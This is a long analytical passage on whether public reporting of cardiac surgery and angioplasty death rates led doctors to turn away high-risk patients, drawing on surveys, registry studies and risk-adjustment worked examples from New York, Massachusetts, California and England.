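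A later study by Hannan and colleagues covered 1994 to 1999, when New York was publishing surgeons' results regularly. Shahian and colleagues report that the number of New York's Medicare bypass patients aged 80 or over rose by 65% in that time and the number of emergency admissions by about 26%. Compared with states that had no reporting or improvement programme, New York had more patients who were over 75, had recently had a heart attack or needed emergency surgery, but fewer with chronic lung disease or diseased arteries outside the heart. This does not look like growing risk aversion, but a study that starts in 1994 can't detect an earlier fall in high-risk patients.

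England offers a test in a different health system. Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007), in *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes*, studied 25,730 patients in the north-west who had a first bypass operation between April 1997 and March 2005. Publication of results began partway through. Shahian and colleagues give the main findings:

- Deaths in hospital fell from 2.4% of patients in the first year to 1.8% in the last.
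- Average predicted risk rose from 3.0% to 3.5%.
- The observed-to-expected ratio fell from 0.8 to 0.51.
- The share of patients at high or very high risk rose from 15.4% before publication to 18.2% after it.

None of this suggests that surgeons withdrew from hard cases, but the share of high-risk patients can rise for more than one reason. If cardiologists were treating more of the easy cases with angioplasty, surgeons would be left with a sicker group even if they had refused some of the sickest patients.

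Average predicted risk can stay the same even when surgeons operate on fewer high-risk patients, which may have happened in California after it began publishing bypass results in the early 2000s. According to Shahian and colleagues, Li's team found that average predicted risk was almost identical in 2003 and 2006, at 3.06% and 3.05%, while actual deaths fell from 2.9% to 2.2%. The number of bypass operations fell by 26.5% over the same period. If the mix of patients stayed the same, surgeons must also have operated on about a quarter fewer high-risk patients. Many of the high-risk patients who didn't have bypass surgery may have had angioplasty instead, and the average doesn't measure whether that was better for them.

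Romano and colleagues looked at what individual California hospitals did after each report. Hospitals with unusually high death rates then operated on patients whose predicted risk was about 0.8 percentage points lower than before, a relative fall of 25%. The state's average risk did not change, so it did not reveal this shift. The hospitals may have refused high-risk patients to improve their scores, or referring doctors may have sent those patients to better hospitals.

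### What surgeons say they did

The surveys give a very different impression.

*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack, 1999) anonymously surveyed all 150 heart surgeons in New York State in 1997, and 104 replied. Of those, 62% said they had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, mainly because of public reporting. Shahian and colleagues' review gives this figure as 67%, but Burack's abstract gives 62%. Refusals were more common among surgeons who had been in practice for less than ten years, did fewer than 100 cases a year, or did not specialise in adult heart surgery.

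Burack also compared bypass patients with patients who had a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. New York did not publish results for aortic tear operations, and surgeons were less likely to turn away high-risk patients who needed one than high-risk bypass patients. This fits the idea that publishing results led surgeons to turn bypass patients away. But a torn aorta usually kills quickly without an operation, while many bypass patients can have drugs or angioplasty instead, so surgeons would probably treat the two groups differently even if no results were published.

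In Pennsylvania, Schneider and Epstein surveyed surgeons and the cardiologists who refer patients to them. Shahian and colleagues report that 63% of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on very ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The cardiologists' answers are useful because they were describing their own difficulties rather than guessing at surgeons' motives. But patients for whom it is harder to find a surgeon may still get an operation.

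British surveys also suggest that some surgeons avoided operating on high-risk patients. According to CTSNet's *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations*, Samer Nashef, a surgeon at Papworth Hospital, reported that 30% of 115 specialists had recommended non-surgical treatment to a high-risk patient to avoid a poor mortality rating. Of the 44 trainees who answered Ganeshan and Baburi's survey, 93% thought that publishing surgeons' results had led to risk aversion.

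Many surgeons disliked public reporting and had a reason to describe it as harmful, so these answers may exaggerate the harm. But admitting to refusing a patient to protect one's own score is unflattering, and surgeons had little to gain personally by inventing it.

### How the surveys and the totals can both be right

In Burack's survey, 62% of surgeons said they had refused a patient because of public reporting, yet 70% said their practice had not changed. At least 32% must therefore have said both, and these surgeons probably refused patients only rarely.

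Rare refusals would be very hard to detect in the state's figures. Suppose that 62% of New York's 150 surgeons each refused one high-risk patient a year, and that none of those 93 patients had surgery elsewhere. Adding them to the 1,391 high-risk operations of 1992 would turn the 73% rise since 1990 into an 85% rise. Without knowing how fast such operations would have grown anyway, nobody could tell that 93 were missing. If each of those surgeons had refused four patients, about a fifth of all high-risk patients would have gone without surgery, and the published rise would still be 73%. Burack's abstract does not say how many patients each surgeon refused, so the survey is consistent with either case.

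Some refused patients will have found another surgeon. Each of them counts as a refusal in a survey and as an operation in the state's total.

Comparing patients' predicted risk can also miss selection, because a surgeon who wants to protect a risk-adjusted score gains by avoiding patients whose real risk is higher than predicted. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, but half really have a 5% risk and half a 15% risk. If surgeons refuse 100 patients from the higher-risk half, the average predicted risk of the remaining 900 is still 10%. The registry would show no change in how ill patients were, even though surgeons had turned away a fifth of the higher-risk group.

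The totals rule out a large drop in surgery on patients who were visibly very ill. They are much less informative about occasional refusals or selection on hidden risk, which the surveys and the theory give reason to expect.

### Who lost and who found a better surgeon

Even a small amount of selection may affect some groups more than others. Werner and colleagues compared bypass rates by race in New York and other states before and after the report cards. According to Shahian and colleagues, the gap between white and black patients widened by 2.0 percentage points, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients by 3.4 points. The gaps may have widened because surgeons expected black and Hispanic patients to do worse in ways that the risk model missed, or because white patients got most of the additional operations, much as healthier patients did in the Medicare study. A wider gap alone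 does not show that surgeons refused more black or Hispanic patients than before.

Other evidence suggests that some high-risk patients moved to better surgeons. *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients* describes a study by Glance and colleagues of New York bypass patients discharged between 1997 and 1999, treated by 189 surgeons at 33 hospitals. Patients at higher risk tended to have surgeons with better scores, even within the same hospital. The effect was small. Shahian and colleagues report that for each 10-point increase in a patient's predicted risk, the surgeon's observed-to-expected ratio was lower by 0.034. For a patient with a 12% predicted risk, that difference would lower the chance of death by about 0.4 percentage points.

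The link between good scores and treating more high-risk patients may not reflect better surgery. Healthcare Economist's *Are high quality cardiac surgeons less likely to operate on high risk patients* (2007) suggests that surgeons with good scores may record more of their patients as high-risk. They may also be older surgeons who care less about scorecards, in which case the pattern could fade as younger surgeons replace them. And if the risk-adjustment model predicts too many deaths among the sickest patients, any surgeon who treats many of them will get a better score without being more skilled.

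Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by using teaching hospitals as a stand-in for good hospitals. After report cards began, the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 11% to 19% at other hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania but stayed about the same at teaching hospitals. Heart-attack patients at teaching hospitals became sicker on average. Patients within each hospital also became more alike, as they would if sicker and healthier patients were going to different hospitals.

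Referring doctors do not seem to have caused much of this matching by reading the scores. Brown, Epstein and Schneider surveyed New York cardiologists in 2011 for *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (2013). Shahian and colleagues report that 94% knew of the report cards but only 25% said the cards had a moderate or substantial effect on their referrals. Refusals may have caused more of the matching. In Burack's survey, the surgeons who refused patients most often had less experience and fewer cases, and a cardiologist whose patient they turned down would have had to try another surgeon. Yet the sicker heart-attack patients in the Medicare study did worse overall, so any benefit they got from the matching did not make up for delays and lost treatment.

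### Surgeon-level scores today

Leivaditis and colleagues' 2026 review lists New York, Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom as places that publish results for individual surgeons. *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes* analysed New York's figures in April 2020, when the latest report on surgeons covered 2014 to 2016. Heart surgeons in England could once decline to take part, but *Professional autonomy and surveillance* (Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues, 2019) reports that participation has been compulsory since 2013.

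The 2026 review calls risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended effect of public reporting, but for bypass surgeons it still relies heavily on surveys, including one in New York that appears to be Burack's. Those surveys date from a time when more patients died. By 2015 the death rate after a first bypass in the United Kingdom had fallen to 1.05%, according to Exworthy and colleagues. A surgeon who does 100 such operations a year on average patients can expect about one death, and a second would double her ratio for the year. Because surgery is safer, each death now affects a surgeon's score more, so surgeons may fear a bad year at least as much as they did in the 1990s.

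## What happened to heart-attack patients when angioplasty was scored

In angioplasty, a cardiologist uses a thin tube called a catheter to carry a balloon to a blocked heart artery, and often leaves a metal mesh tube called a stent to hold the artery open. In 1992, New York became the first state to publish death rates after angioplasty, according to Cardiovascular Business, a trade publication. Massachusetts followed in 2003. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology*, a 2022 paper, lists four states with mandatory reporting: Massachusetts, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington.

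Shahian and colleagues find the evidence of refusals much more consistent and compelling for angioplasty than for heart surgery. One reason is that most deaths after angioplasty occur among people who have just had a heart attack, since a planned angioplasty on a stable patient is very safe. The patients at highest risk are those in cardiogenic shock and those resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. Cardiologists have to decide about them quickly, and patients that ill can rarely look for another doctor, so matching is less likely to help them than in planned surgery. Researchers can also make better comparisons, because hospital records list people admitted with a heart attack whether or not they had angioplasty, and some states publish results while their neighbours don't.

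A heart-attack patient in shock can die because a doctor refuses to perform angioplasty. In SHOCK, a randomised trial, 50.3% of the patients assigned to early treatment to restore blood flow died within six months, compared with 63.1% of those who were first stabilised with other care. Healio's *Invasive management benefited patients with cardiogenic shock, acute MI* (2015) reports a wider gap in hospital records, where 37.7% of shock patients treated invasively died in hospital, compared with 59.7% of the rest. Part of that gap is probably due to doctors choosing to treat patients with better chances. The SHOCK trial also found no benefit for patients aged 75 or over, so declining to treat an elderly patient in shock this way isn't necessarily a mistake.

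### New York against Michigan

Moscucci's team made the first well-known comparison, using angioplasty patients at 34 hospitals in New York and 8 in Michigan. Michigan did not publish results. Shahian and colleagues report that patients in shock accounted for 2.56% of the procedures in Michigan and 0.38% in New York. Heart-attack patients made up 14.4% in Michigan and 8.7% in New York. The median hospital's predicted death rate was 1.63% in Michigan and 0.76% in New York.

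Edward Hannan objected that New York defined shock much more strictly than Michigan did. That could account for part of the nearly sevenfold difference in shock patients, but not for the smaller share of heart attacks among the patients New York's cardiologists treated. Both figures are shares of procedures, though, so if New York's cardiologists did more planned angioplasties on stable patients, emergencies would make up a smaller share of their work even if they never refused one.

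Boyden's team later compared the same two states using a national registry with standardised data. In 2011 and 2012, patients in shock accounted for 1.6% of angioplasties in New York and 2.4% in Michigan. The gap was smaller than in the earlier comparison, perhaps because both states' figures came from one registry, or because New York had by then stopped counting many shock patients in its scores.

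Apolito's team avoided the problem of shares by studying patients in shock, whether or not they had angioplasty. They compared 220 patients in New York with 325 in other states. According to Shahian and colleagues, the New York patients had about half the odds of having angioplasty, after adjustment for differences between the patients. Their odds of having the diagnostic X-ray of the heart arteries that comes before angioplasty were also about half as high.

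### Everyone admitted with a heart attack

Two larger studies applied the same approach to heart attacks in general. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) used Medicare records for about 98,000 patients from 2002 to 2010 to compare New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with seven nearby states that did not publish results. *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* (Waldo, McCabe and colleagues, 2015) studied 84,121 patients from 2005 to 2011, including patients outside Medicare. It compared New York and Massachusetts with six other states and left out Pennsylvania.

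Both teams report odds ratios. The odds of treatment are the number of patients treated divided by the number not treated. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in Joynt's study had angioplasty in the reporting states, against 42.7% elsewhere, a difference of about five patients in every hundred. The odds were about 0.61 and 0.75, and the odds ratio was 0.82 after adjustment for differences in the patients' health.

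| Reporting states compared with other states (odds ratios) | Joynt and colleagues | Waldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty, all heart attacks | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Angioplasty, severe heart attacks (STEMI) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Angioplasty, shock or cardiac arrest | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Death, all heart attacks | No difference | 1.21 |

The gap in treatment was widest among patients with STEMI, the kind of heart attack in which a clot usually blocks an artery completely. These patients are very ill and tend to benefit most from quick angioplasty.

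Joynt and colleagues also compared Massachusetts before and after it began publishing results, because doctors in New York may differ from doctors in Vermont for reasons unrelated to publication. Before publication, 40.6% of heart-attack patients in Massachusetts had angioplasty, compared with 41.8% in states without reporting. Afterwards, the figures were 41.1% and 45.6%. Among patients with shock or cardiac arrest, the rate went from 44.2% to 43.9% in Massachusetts and from 36.6% to 44.8% in the other states.

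Massachusetts cardiologists kept treating about the same share of these patients, while cardiologists in other states began treating more. If publication had an effect, it held back an increase in Massachusetts. But Massachusetts had started with a higher rate for its sickest patients, so the other states may have been catching up.

It is also unclear whether patients died as a result. Waldo and colleagues found higher odds of death in hospital in the reporting states, but Joynt and colleagues found no difference in mortality. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting* (2012) gives two possible explanations for the lower treatment rates in Joynt's study: doctors may have feared bad outcomes, or they may have skipped futile or unnecessary procedures. Equal death rates fit the second explanation but don't rule out the first. If five fewer patients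 in every hundred had angioplasty, and it would have saved one in ten of them, mortality would be only half a percentage point higher, which other differences between states could easily hide.

Waldo's result is more worrying, but it comes from comparing states without any figures from before reporting began. Some of the extra deaths could be due to differences between patients or hospitals that aren't in the records.

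### Why the death rate of treated patients can mislead

In the largest study of the subject, Cavender's team analysed 1,340,213 angioplasties performed between mid-2009 and mid-2011 and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Shahian and colleagues report that average predicted risk was almost identical in reporting and non-reporting states, at 1.37% and 1.39%, while the odds of dying in hospital were 20% lower in the reporting states. Among emergency patients, predicted risk was higher in the reporting states.

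On these figures, cardiologists in reporting states treated patients who were just as ill and got better results. But Cavender's team acknowledged that their data covered only people who had the procedure, so cardiologists may have avoided patients with high risks that average predicted risk doesn't reveal. The higher predicted risk of the emergency patients is harder to explain by avoidance. It may mean that cardiologists accepted riskier cases, or that hospitals recorded risk factors more fully where these affected their scores.

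Waldo and colleagues found the same advantage among treated patients, whose odds of death in the reporting states were 0.71 times those in non-reporting states, while the ratio for untreated patients was 1.30. Selecting lower-risk patients for treatment would push both figures in these directions even if it harmed nobody, so Shahian and colleagues overstate the case when they call the untreated patients' worse outcomes a compelling demonstration of the harm that risk aversion does.

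In an invented example, 100 people have heart attacks and a hospital treats 50 of them with angioplasty. It then stops treating the ten sickest of those 50, three of whom would have died after the procedure.

| | Before | After, if the procedure would have helped the ten | After, if it would have made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among treated patients | 5 of 50 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
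| Deaths among untreated patients | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Deaths among all patients | 15 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

In both cases, the hospital's results for treated patients look twice as good, and its untreated patients do worse. Only the bottom row shows whether the refusals led to more deaths. The relevant results are therefore the 1.21 for all heart-attack patients in Waldo's study and the absence of any difference in Joynt's.

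Selection may not explain all of the advantage among treated patients. When Boyden's team matched patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan, the New York patients were less likely to need emergency bypass surgery afterwards and less likely to need a blood transfusion. More careful work could explain these differences, but so could less hidden risk among the New York patients.

### What hospitals did after a bad result

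McCabe's team followed hospitals in Massachusetts between 2003 and 2010, during which the state identified four busy angioplasty programmes as outliers, meaning that their death rates were so far above expectation that chance was an unlikely explanation. Shahian and colleagues report that patients treated at these hospitals afterwards had an average predicted risk of death of 1.08%, against 1.58% at other hospitals. The outliers' predicted risk fell by 18% from its earlier level, after adjusting for the statewide trend.

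This is fairly good evidence that a bad score changes which patients a hospital treats. A hospital worried about its score has good reason to record more risk factors, but that would have raised predicted risk, so more thorough record-keeping can't explain the change. The change was clearest among patients with neither shock nor a severe heart attack, for whom doctors have more freedom to choose another treatment. Among emergency patients, predicted risk did not differ significantly between the outliers and other hospitals, but there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. McCabe's team had no data on people who never had angioplasty, so the patients these hospitals stopped treating may have gone to better hospitals, as may also have happened after California's bypass reports.

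Narins's team surveyed the cardiologists named in New York's angioplasty report cards for 1998 to 2000. Of those who replied, 79% said the report cards influenced whether they offered angioplasty to high-risk patients, and 83% thought that some patients who might benefit from it would not get it because the state published individual doctors' results. Like the surgeons in similar surveys, they disliked the system and so had reason to criticise it.

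Cardiologists may also have had few ways to improve their figures other than choosing their patients. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, which reviews 1,163 deaths, describes how the causes have changed. In the 1990s, most patients who died after angioplasty had suffered a complication of the procedure. In more recent research, most deaths resulted from how ill the patients already were, and few were preventable. A cardiologist with few preventable deaths can't lower her death rate much through better technique, so her score depends more on which patients she treats.

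### New York stops counting patients in shock

New York's decision to leave patients in shock out of its published results gave researchers something close to an experiment. If cardiologists had been avoiding these patients for fear of their scores, they should have treated more of them once the patients no longer counted. The exclusion began as a trial in 2006 and became permanent in 2008 (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016, *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*).

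A second study by McCabe and colleagues, also from 2016, covered 45,977 patients who had a heart attack with shock, a quarter of them in New York. According to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, the study compared 2002–2005 with 2006–2012, in New York and in four states that had either no public reporting or no such exclusion. After adjustment, New York patients were 28% more likely to have angioplasty in the later period than in the earlier one, compared with a 9% increase in the other states. *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (Clark, 2016) reports that the adjusted risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% elsewhere.

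The fall in deaths is too large for the additional angioplasties to explain. By Bangalore's figures, about 31% of New York's shock patients had angioplasty before the change. Raising that share by 28% instead of 9% means treating about six more patients in every hundred. If half of all shock patients would otherwise have died, lowering the death rate by 24% instead of 9% means seven or eight fewer deaths in every hundred. The additional angioplasties could not have prevented that many deaths even if every one had saved a life.

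Something else must have helped. New York's hospitals may have improved their care of shock patients, such as by doing more bypass operations. Doctors may also have started to diagnose shock in patients who were less ill, because the deaths of shock patients no longer counted in their scores. That would raise the treatment rate and lower the death rate of "shock patients" without changing anyone's care. Zimmet points out in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* that doctors in New York did more right-heart catheterisations after the rule changed. This test measures pressures inside the heart, and its results can show that a patient qualifies for the exclusion. Doctors may have been gathering evidence to get patients excluded, or they may have been assessing very ill people more carefully.

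Bangalore and colleagues also cast doubt on the rise in treatment. They matched New York patients with similar patients in Michigan, which had no public reporting and so no rule to change.

| Shock patients who had angioplasty | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points and Michigan's by nearly 17. Compared with Michigan, New York seems to have gained nothing from the exclusion. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results.

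The two studies differ on what would have happened in New York without the new rule. McCabe's team had far more patients. Bangalore's matched sample had only 2,126, spread over two states and ten years, so its estimates are less precise. That is a reason to give McCabe's result more weight, but the effect is not well established because it depends so much on the choice of comparison states.

Both teams found that New York's cardiologists still treated a smaller share of shock patients than cardiologists elsewhere. In a commentary described in Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients*, Kirtane and colleagues suggested that the exclusion might not go far enough. Cardiologists may have kept avoiding patients who were very ill but did not meet the state's strict definition of shock. Kirtane and colleagues also wanted strict criteria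 to stop hospitals from abusing the exclusion, but strict criteria make it harder to cover all of these patients. New York's lower rate might also have little to do with scores. Both studies begin in 2002, ten years after the state first published angioplasty results, so they can't show whether its doctors were already more cautious before publication began.

In 2010 New York also excluded from its scoring some patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) covers 26,379 people who had a heart attack and a cardiac arrest between 2003 and 2013. Before the change, New York's patients were 21% less likely to have angioplasty than patients in the comparison states. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, and chance could easily explain the smaller gap. Deaths also did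 not fall faster in New York than in the comparison states.

Something other than fear of the scores may have held doctors back in these cases. A cardiologist can reopen the artery of a patient whose brain will never recover, and she often can't tell beforehand whether it will. But the null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Strom's team counted all patients with a cardiac arrest and the exclusion applied to only some of them.

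### Massachusetts tries a new risk factor

Massachusetts first tried to make the score fairer to doctors who treated the sickest patients, without removing those patients from it. The share of its angioplasties performed on patients in shock had fallen from 2.28% in 2003 to 1.29% in 2005. Resnic and colleagues, who studied the decline, suggested that cardiologists were drifting from dangerous but very useful procedures towards safe ones that did less good. In late 2005 the state added a risk factor called "compassionate use" to its model. According to Shahian and colleagues, it applied to patients who met any of these conditions:

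- They arrived in a coma and needed an emergency procedure.
- A machine was supporting their circulation during the angioplasty.
- They needed continuing cardiopulmonary resuscitation before the procedure could begin.

Only 96 of the 5,588 patients treated for shock or a severe heart attack between 2005 and 2007 met the definition, but 69.8% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the others. Fewer than 2% of the patients therefore accounted for more than a fifth of the deaths.

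Suppose a hospital has 5 observed and 5 expected deaths, so its O/E ratio is 1.0. If it accepts such a patient, his true risk of death is 70%, and the old model predicts 20%, the hospital's expected ratio rises to 5.7 ÷ 5.2, or about 1.10. If the new model correctly predicts 70%, the expected ratio stays at 1.0.

By 2007 the share of angioplasties performed on patients in shock had risen to 1.7%, which suggests that cardiologists had become more willing to accept them. This is weak evidence, because there is no comparison state and the share was still well below its 2003 level. But the rise is in the expected direction, and it followed a change that directly addressed the cardiologists' complaint.

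The new risk factor also gave hospitals a strong incentive to upcode. If the same hospital treats a patient with a 5% risk and wrongly claims him as compassionate use, his predicted risk jumps to about 70%. The hospital's expected O/E then falls to 5.05 ÷ 5.7, or 0.89, an improvement of more than a tenth from one false claim. Massachusetts therefore had clinical experts review each claim. They accepted 91 of 128 claims (71%) in 2009 and 78% in 2014.

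Hospitals may have misread the rules rather than cheated, and the higher acceptance rate in 2014 may mean that they had learned to apply them. But without review, more than a quarter of the claims made in 2009 would have given hospitals credit for a risk that the experts did not think the patients had. The definition also includes the use of a machine to support the circulation, which is the cardiologist's decision.

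In 2010 the state went further and began letting hospitals leave some patients at "exceptional risk" out of the published results, according to Cardiovascular Business' *PCI use drops in states with public reporting*. Joynt called this "a step in the right direction". Mass-DAC's *Adult Percutaneous Coronary Interventions in Massachusetts* (2015), the state's official report, sets out separate criteria for compassionate use and exceptional risk. Exclusions need at least as much checking as risk factors, because a hospital gains most by claiming an exclusion for patients who are likely to die. The score also doesn't measure how well the hospital treats the patients it leaves out.

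### Recent evidence from New York

Most patients in New York who have a severe heart attack with shock now get invasive treatment. Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, studied such patients at 11 hospitals between January 2016 and August 2022. Doctors treated 87% of them invasively; 63% had angioplasty and 8% had bypass surgery.

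That can't be fairly compared with the much lower 31% who had angioplasty in Bangalore's earliest period, because Adi and colleagues included only patients with STEMI, and all their hospitals were in one registry. *Differences Between STEMI and NSTEMI Complicated by Cardiogenic Shock*, a study of 1,375 patients in an 11-hospital system over the same years, shows how much the type of heart attack matters. Among patients who had a catheter examination of the left side of the heart, 73% of those with STEMI had angioplasty, compared with 35% of those with other heart attacks.

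Adi and colleagues also read the medical notes to find out why doctors had not treated the remaining 13% invasively. The most common reasons were uncertainty about brain damage (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other medical conditions (25%). Of the patients not treated invasively, 81% died in hospital, compared with 27% of those who were.

The researchers still suspect that risk aversion played a part in many of these decisions. The notes neither confirm nor refute this, because all three reasons are legitimate grounds for not performing angioplasty, and a doctor worried about her score would be unlikely to record that worry. A similar review in a state that doesn't publish results would be more informative, because doctors there face the same medical uncertainties without a public score to protect.

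## How well risk adjustment protects those who take hard cases

After risk adjustment, high-risk bypass patients in New York had about the same death rate as other patients, although doctors who worry about their scores often assume that very ill patients will make them look worse. Edward Hannan and colleagues compared the two groups in *Assessment of coronary artery bypass graft surgery performance in New York* (1997), using the results of 31 hospitals and 87 surgeons from 1990 to 1992. They counted patients as high-risk if the state's model gave them at least a 7.5% chance of dying. According to Shahian and colleagues, 3,281 of the 44,918 patients were in that group, and 15.88% of them died, compared with 1.96% of the others. The adjusted rates were 2.94% for high-risk patients and 3.02% for the others. The model had predicted about 530 deaths among the high-risk patients, and 521 occurred.

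Hannan's team also calculated each surgeon's adjusted death rate with and without high-risk patients. Including those patients raised the rate for 46 of the 87 surgeons and lowered it or left it unchanged for the other 41. A fair model should produce a roughly even split like this.

### Larger tests of the models

Two national studies repeated the test with far more patients. *The Impact of High-Risk Cases on Hospitals’ Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (Englum, Saha-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2015) examined bypass surgery, and *The impact of extreme-risk cases on hospitals' risk-adjusted percutaneous coronary intervention mortality* (Sherwood, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) examined angioplasty. Both divided hospitals into fifths by their patients' average predicted risk.

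| | Englum and colleagues (bypass) | Sherwood and colleagues (angioplasty) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 494,955 | 624,286 |
| Hospitals | 1,002 | 1,168 |
| O/E, highest-risk fifth of hospitals | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| O/E, lowest-risk fifth of hospitals | Not significantly different from 1 | 1.10 |

In both studies, the hospitals with the sickest patients had fewer deaths than the model predicted. Both teams also simulated a run of unusually hard cases. Englum and colleagues analysed each hospital's highest-risk patients from three years as if they had all arrived in one "nightmare year", and the results were much the same. Sherwood and colleagues similarly combined two years of high-risk angioplasties and found no harm to hospitals' ratings.

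Shahian, one of Englum's co-authors, and his colleagues conclude that the bypass model gives "overprotection" to those who treat the sickest patients. The model did predict too many deaths among the 1% of patients with a predicted risk above 20%. But a hospital can also have a low O/E because its surgeons are better or because it records risk factors more thoroughly. More thorough recording would raise a hospital's predicted risk and lower its O/E, which could explain the low O/E at hospitals with the highest predicted risk even if their patients were no sicker than anyone else's.

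These comparisons also cover whole hospitals, where most patients are not extreme cases. In Englum's study, average predicted risk was 2.87% in the highest-risk fifth of hospitals and 1.46% in the lowest. The protection may not extend to the most desperate operations. At 19 American centres, deaths among "salvage" patients, such as those who need resuscitation on the way to the operating theatre, were 41% higher than the national surgical models predicted.

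### What happens if a hospital drops its riskiest patients

The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study* (2022) describes another test of whether hard cases hurt a hospital's score. Aswin Nathan and colleagues took national angioplasty records, removed the cases in the top 10% of predicted risk at each hospital, and recalculated adjusted mortality. It fell at 56.4% of hospitals and rose at 39%, according to a summary by Medranda, Case and colleagues. Nothing about a hospital or its patients predicted whether its adjusted mortality would rise or fall. Nathan called it "irrational" to avoid risky patients for the sake of a score.

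That seems too strong if a hospital cares only about its score, because more hospitals gained than lost. But no hospital could have known in advance that it would gain, and all would have had to turn away patients who might have needed the procedure.

A newer study simulated the same strategy among 43,907 patients treated at 398 hospitals in 2021 with TAVR, in which doctors replace a narrowed heart valve through a catheter. The American College of Cardiology's *Does Excluding High-Risk TAVR Patients Improve Hospital-Level Performance Metrics?* (2026) reports that excluding the riskiest 10% did not improve hospitals' adjusted results on average. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) changed by an average of only −0.003, but the standard deviation of the change was 0.633, so many hospitals' ratios rose or fell substantially.

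Hospitals may avoid risky patients even if doing so does little for their scores. In Penn LDI's *When Hospitals Get Busier, Black Patients Face Higher Death Risk*, an interview from a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Nathan reports that 3.5% of patients in a national sample qualified for angioplasty but did not receive it. He regards this as evidence of risk avoidance. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the reason was fear of a bad score, a medical concern, or the patient's wishes.

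All these simulations remove patients by predicted risk, which the adjustment already accounts for. They are good evidence against the belief that visibly ill patients ruin a score, but they can't test selection on hidden risk, because registry data don't show which patients have it.

### Why a model can be right on average and still penalise a surgeon

Some of the models' accuracy comes from how they are fitted. New York's analysts fit their model to the same operations they then score. Logistic regression makes predicted deaths equal actual deaths in total and within each group for which the model has a yes-or-no field, such as patients on dialysis. This doesn't guarantee a correct total for everyone above 7.5% risk, so Hannan's result is still informative, but predicting deaths among new patients is a harder test.

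*A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* describes the British angioplasty model, which was built from procedures done between 2007 and 2011. When it was tested on procedures from 2012, its predictions still matched the results well.

A risk-adjustment model can learn only from patients whom doctors accepted. Suppose ten equally skilled surgeons are each offered 100 patients who look identical in the registry. In each group, half the patients have a 5% risk of dying and half have a 15% risk, and the surgeons can tell them apart. Nine surgeons refuse the riskier half, while the tenth operates on everyone. Across the 550 operations, 32.5 patients die on average, so the model predicts a risk of about 5.9% for every patient.

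| | Patients | Expected deaths | Average actual deaths | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine selective surgeons | 50 | 2.95 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| The surgeon who accepts everyone | 100 | 5.9 | 10 | 1.69 |
| All ten together | 550 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1.00 |

The model is perfectly calibrated for these operations, yet the surgeon who refused nobody has twice the O/E of her equally skilled colleagues. If all ten had accepted everyone, the predicted risk would have been 10% and she would have scored 1.0. The O/E of a surgeon who accepts everyone rises as more of her colleagues select their patients.

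Real surgeons can't sort patients this well. How much protection the adjustment gives therefore depends on how much they know that the model doesn't.

### What surgeons can see that the models can't

In *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, a study of a single heart unit, 28 of the 49 patients who did not have an operation had a EuroSCORE of 5 or less, a predicted risk of no more than about 5%. Other reasons for not having surgery, such as mild symptoms, arteries unsuitable for a bypass or the patient's own refusal, account for only about 16 patients, so the surgeons must have considered at least 12 of the 28 too high-risk despite their fairly low scores.

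The surgeons had picked out a group who were very ill. Fifteen of the 49 patients died, and 14 of those had been considered too high-risk for surgery. Only 58% of the high-risk group were still alive two years later. But deaths without surgery can't show how accurately the surgeons had judged the risk of operating.

*Predicting mortality in high-risk coronary artery bypass* (2012) compared surgeons' and a risk model's predictions with the results of surgery. It covered 181 American veterans whose surgeons had put their risk of death at 10% or higher before bypass surgery. The surgeon's estimate and the model's differed at least twofold in 62% of cases. In just over half of those cases, the surgeon had considered something that the model left out, most often the possible need for an additional procedure, poor mobility or liver disease.

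On average, the surgeons predicted that 12.0% of these patients would die and the model predicted 7.5%. In fact, 6.1% died within 30 days or before leaving hospital. The surgeons seem to have been too pessimistic, but the study's design makes them look worse than they were. The 10% threshold was likely to include patients whose risk a surgeon had overestimated and exclude those whose risk a surgeon had underestimated. After 180 days, 11.0% had died, which is close to the surgeons' prediction. The surgeons may have recognised a real danger that mostly came too late to affect a 30-day score.

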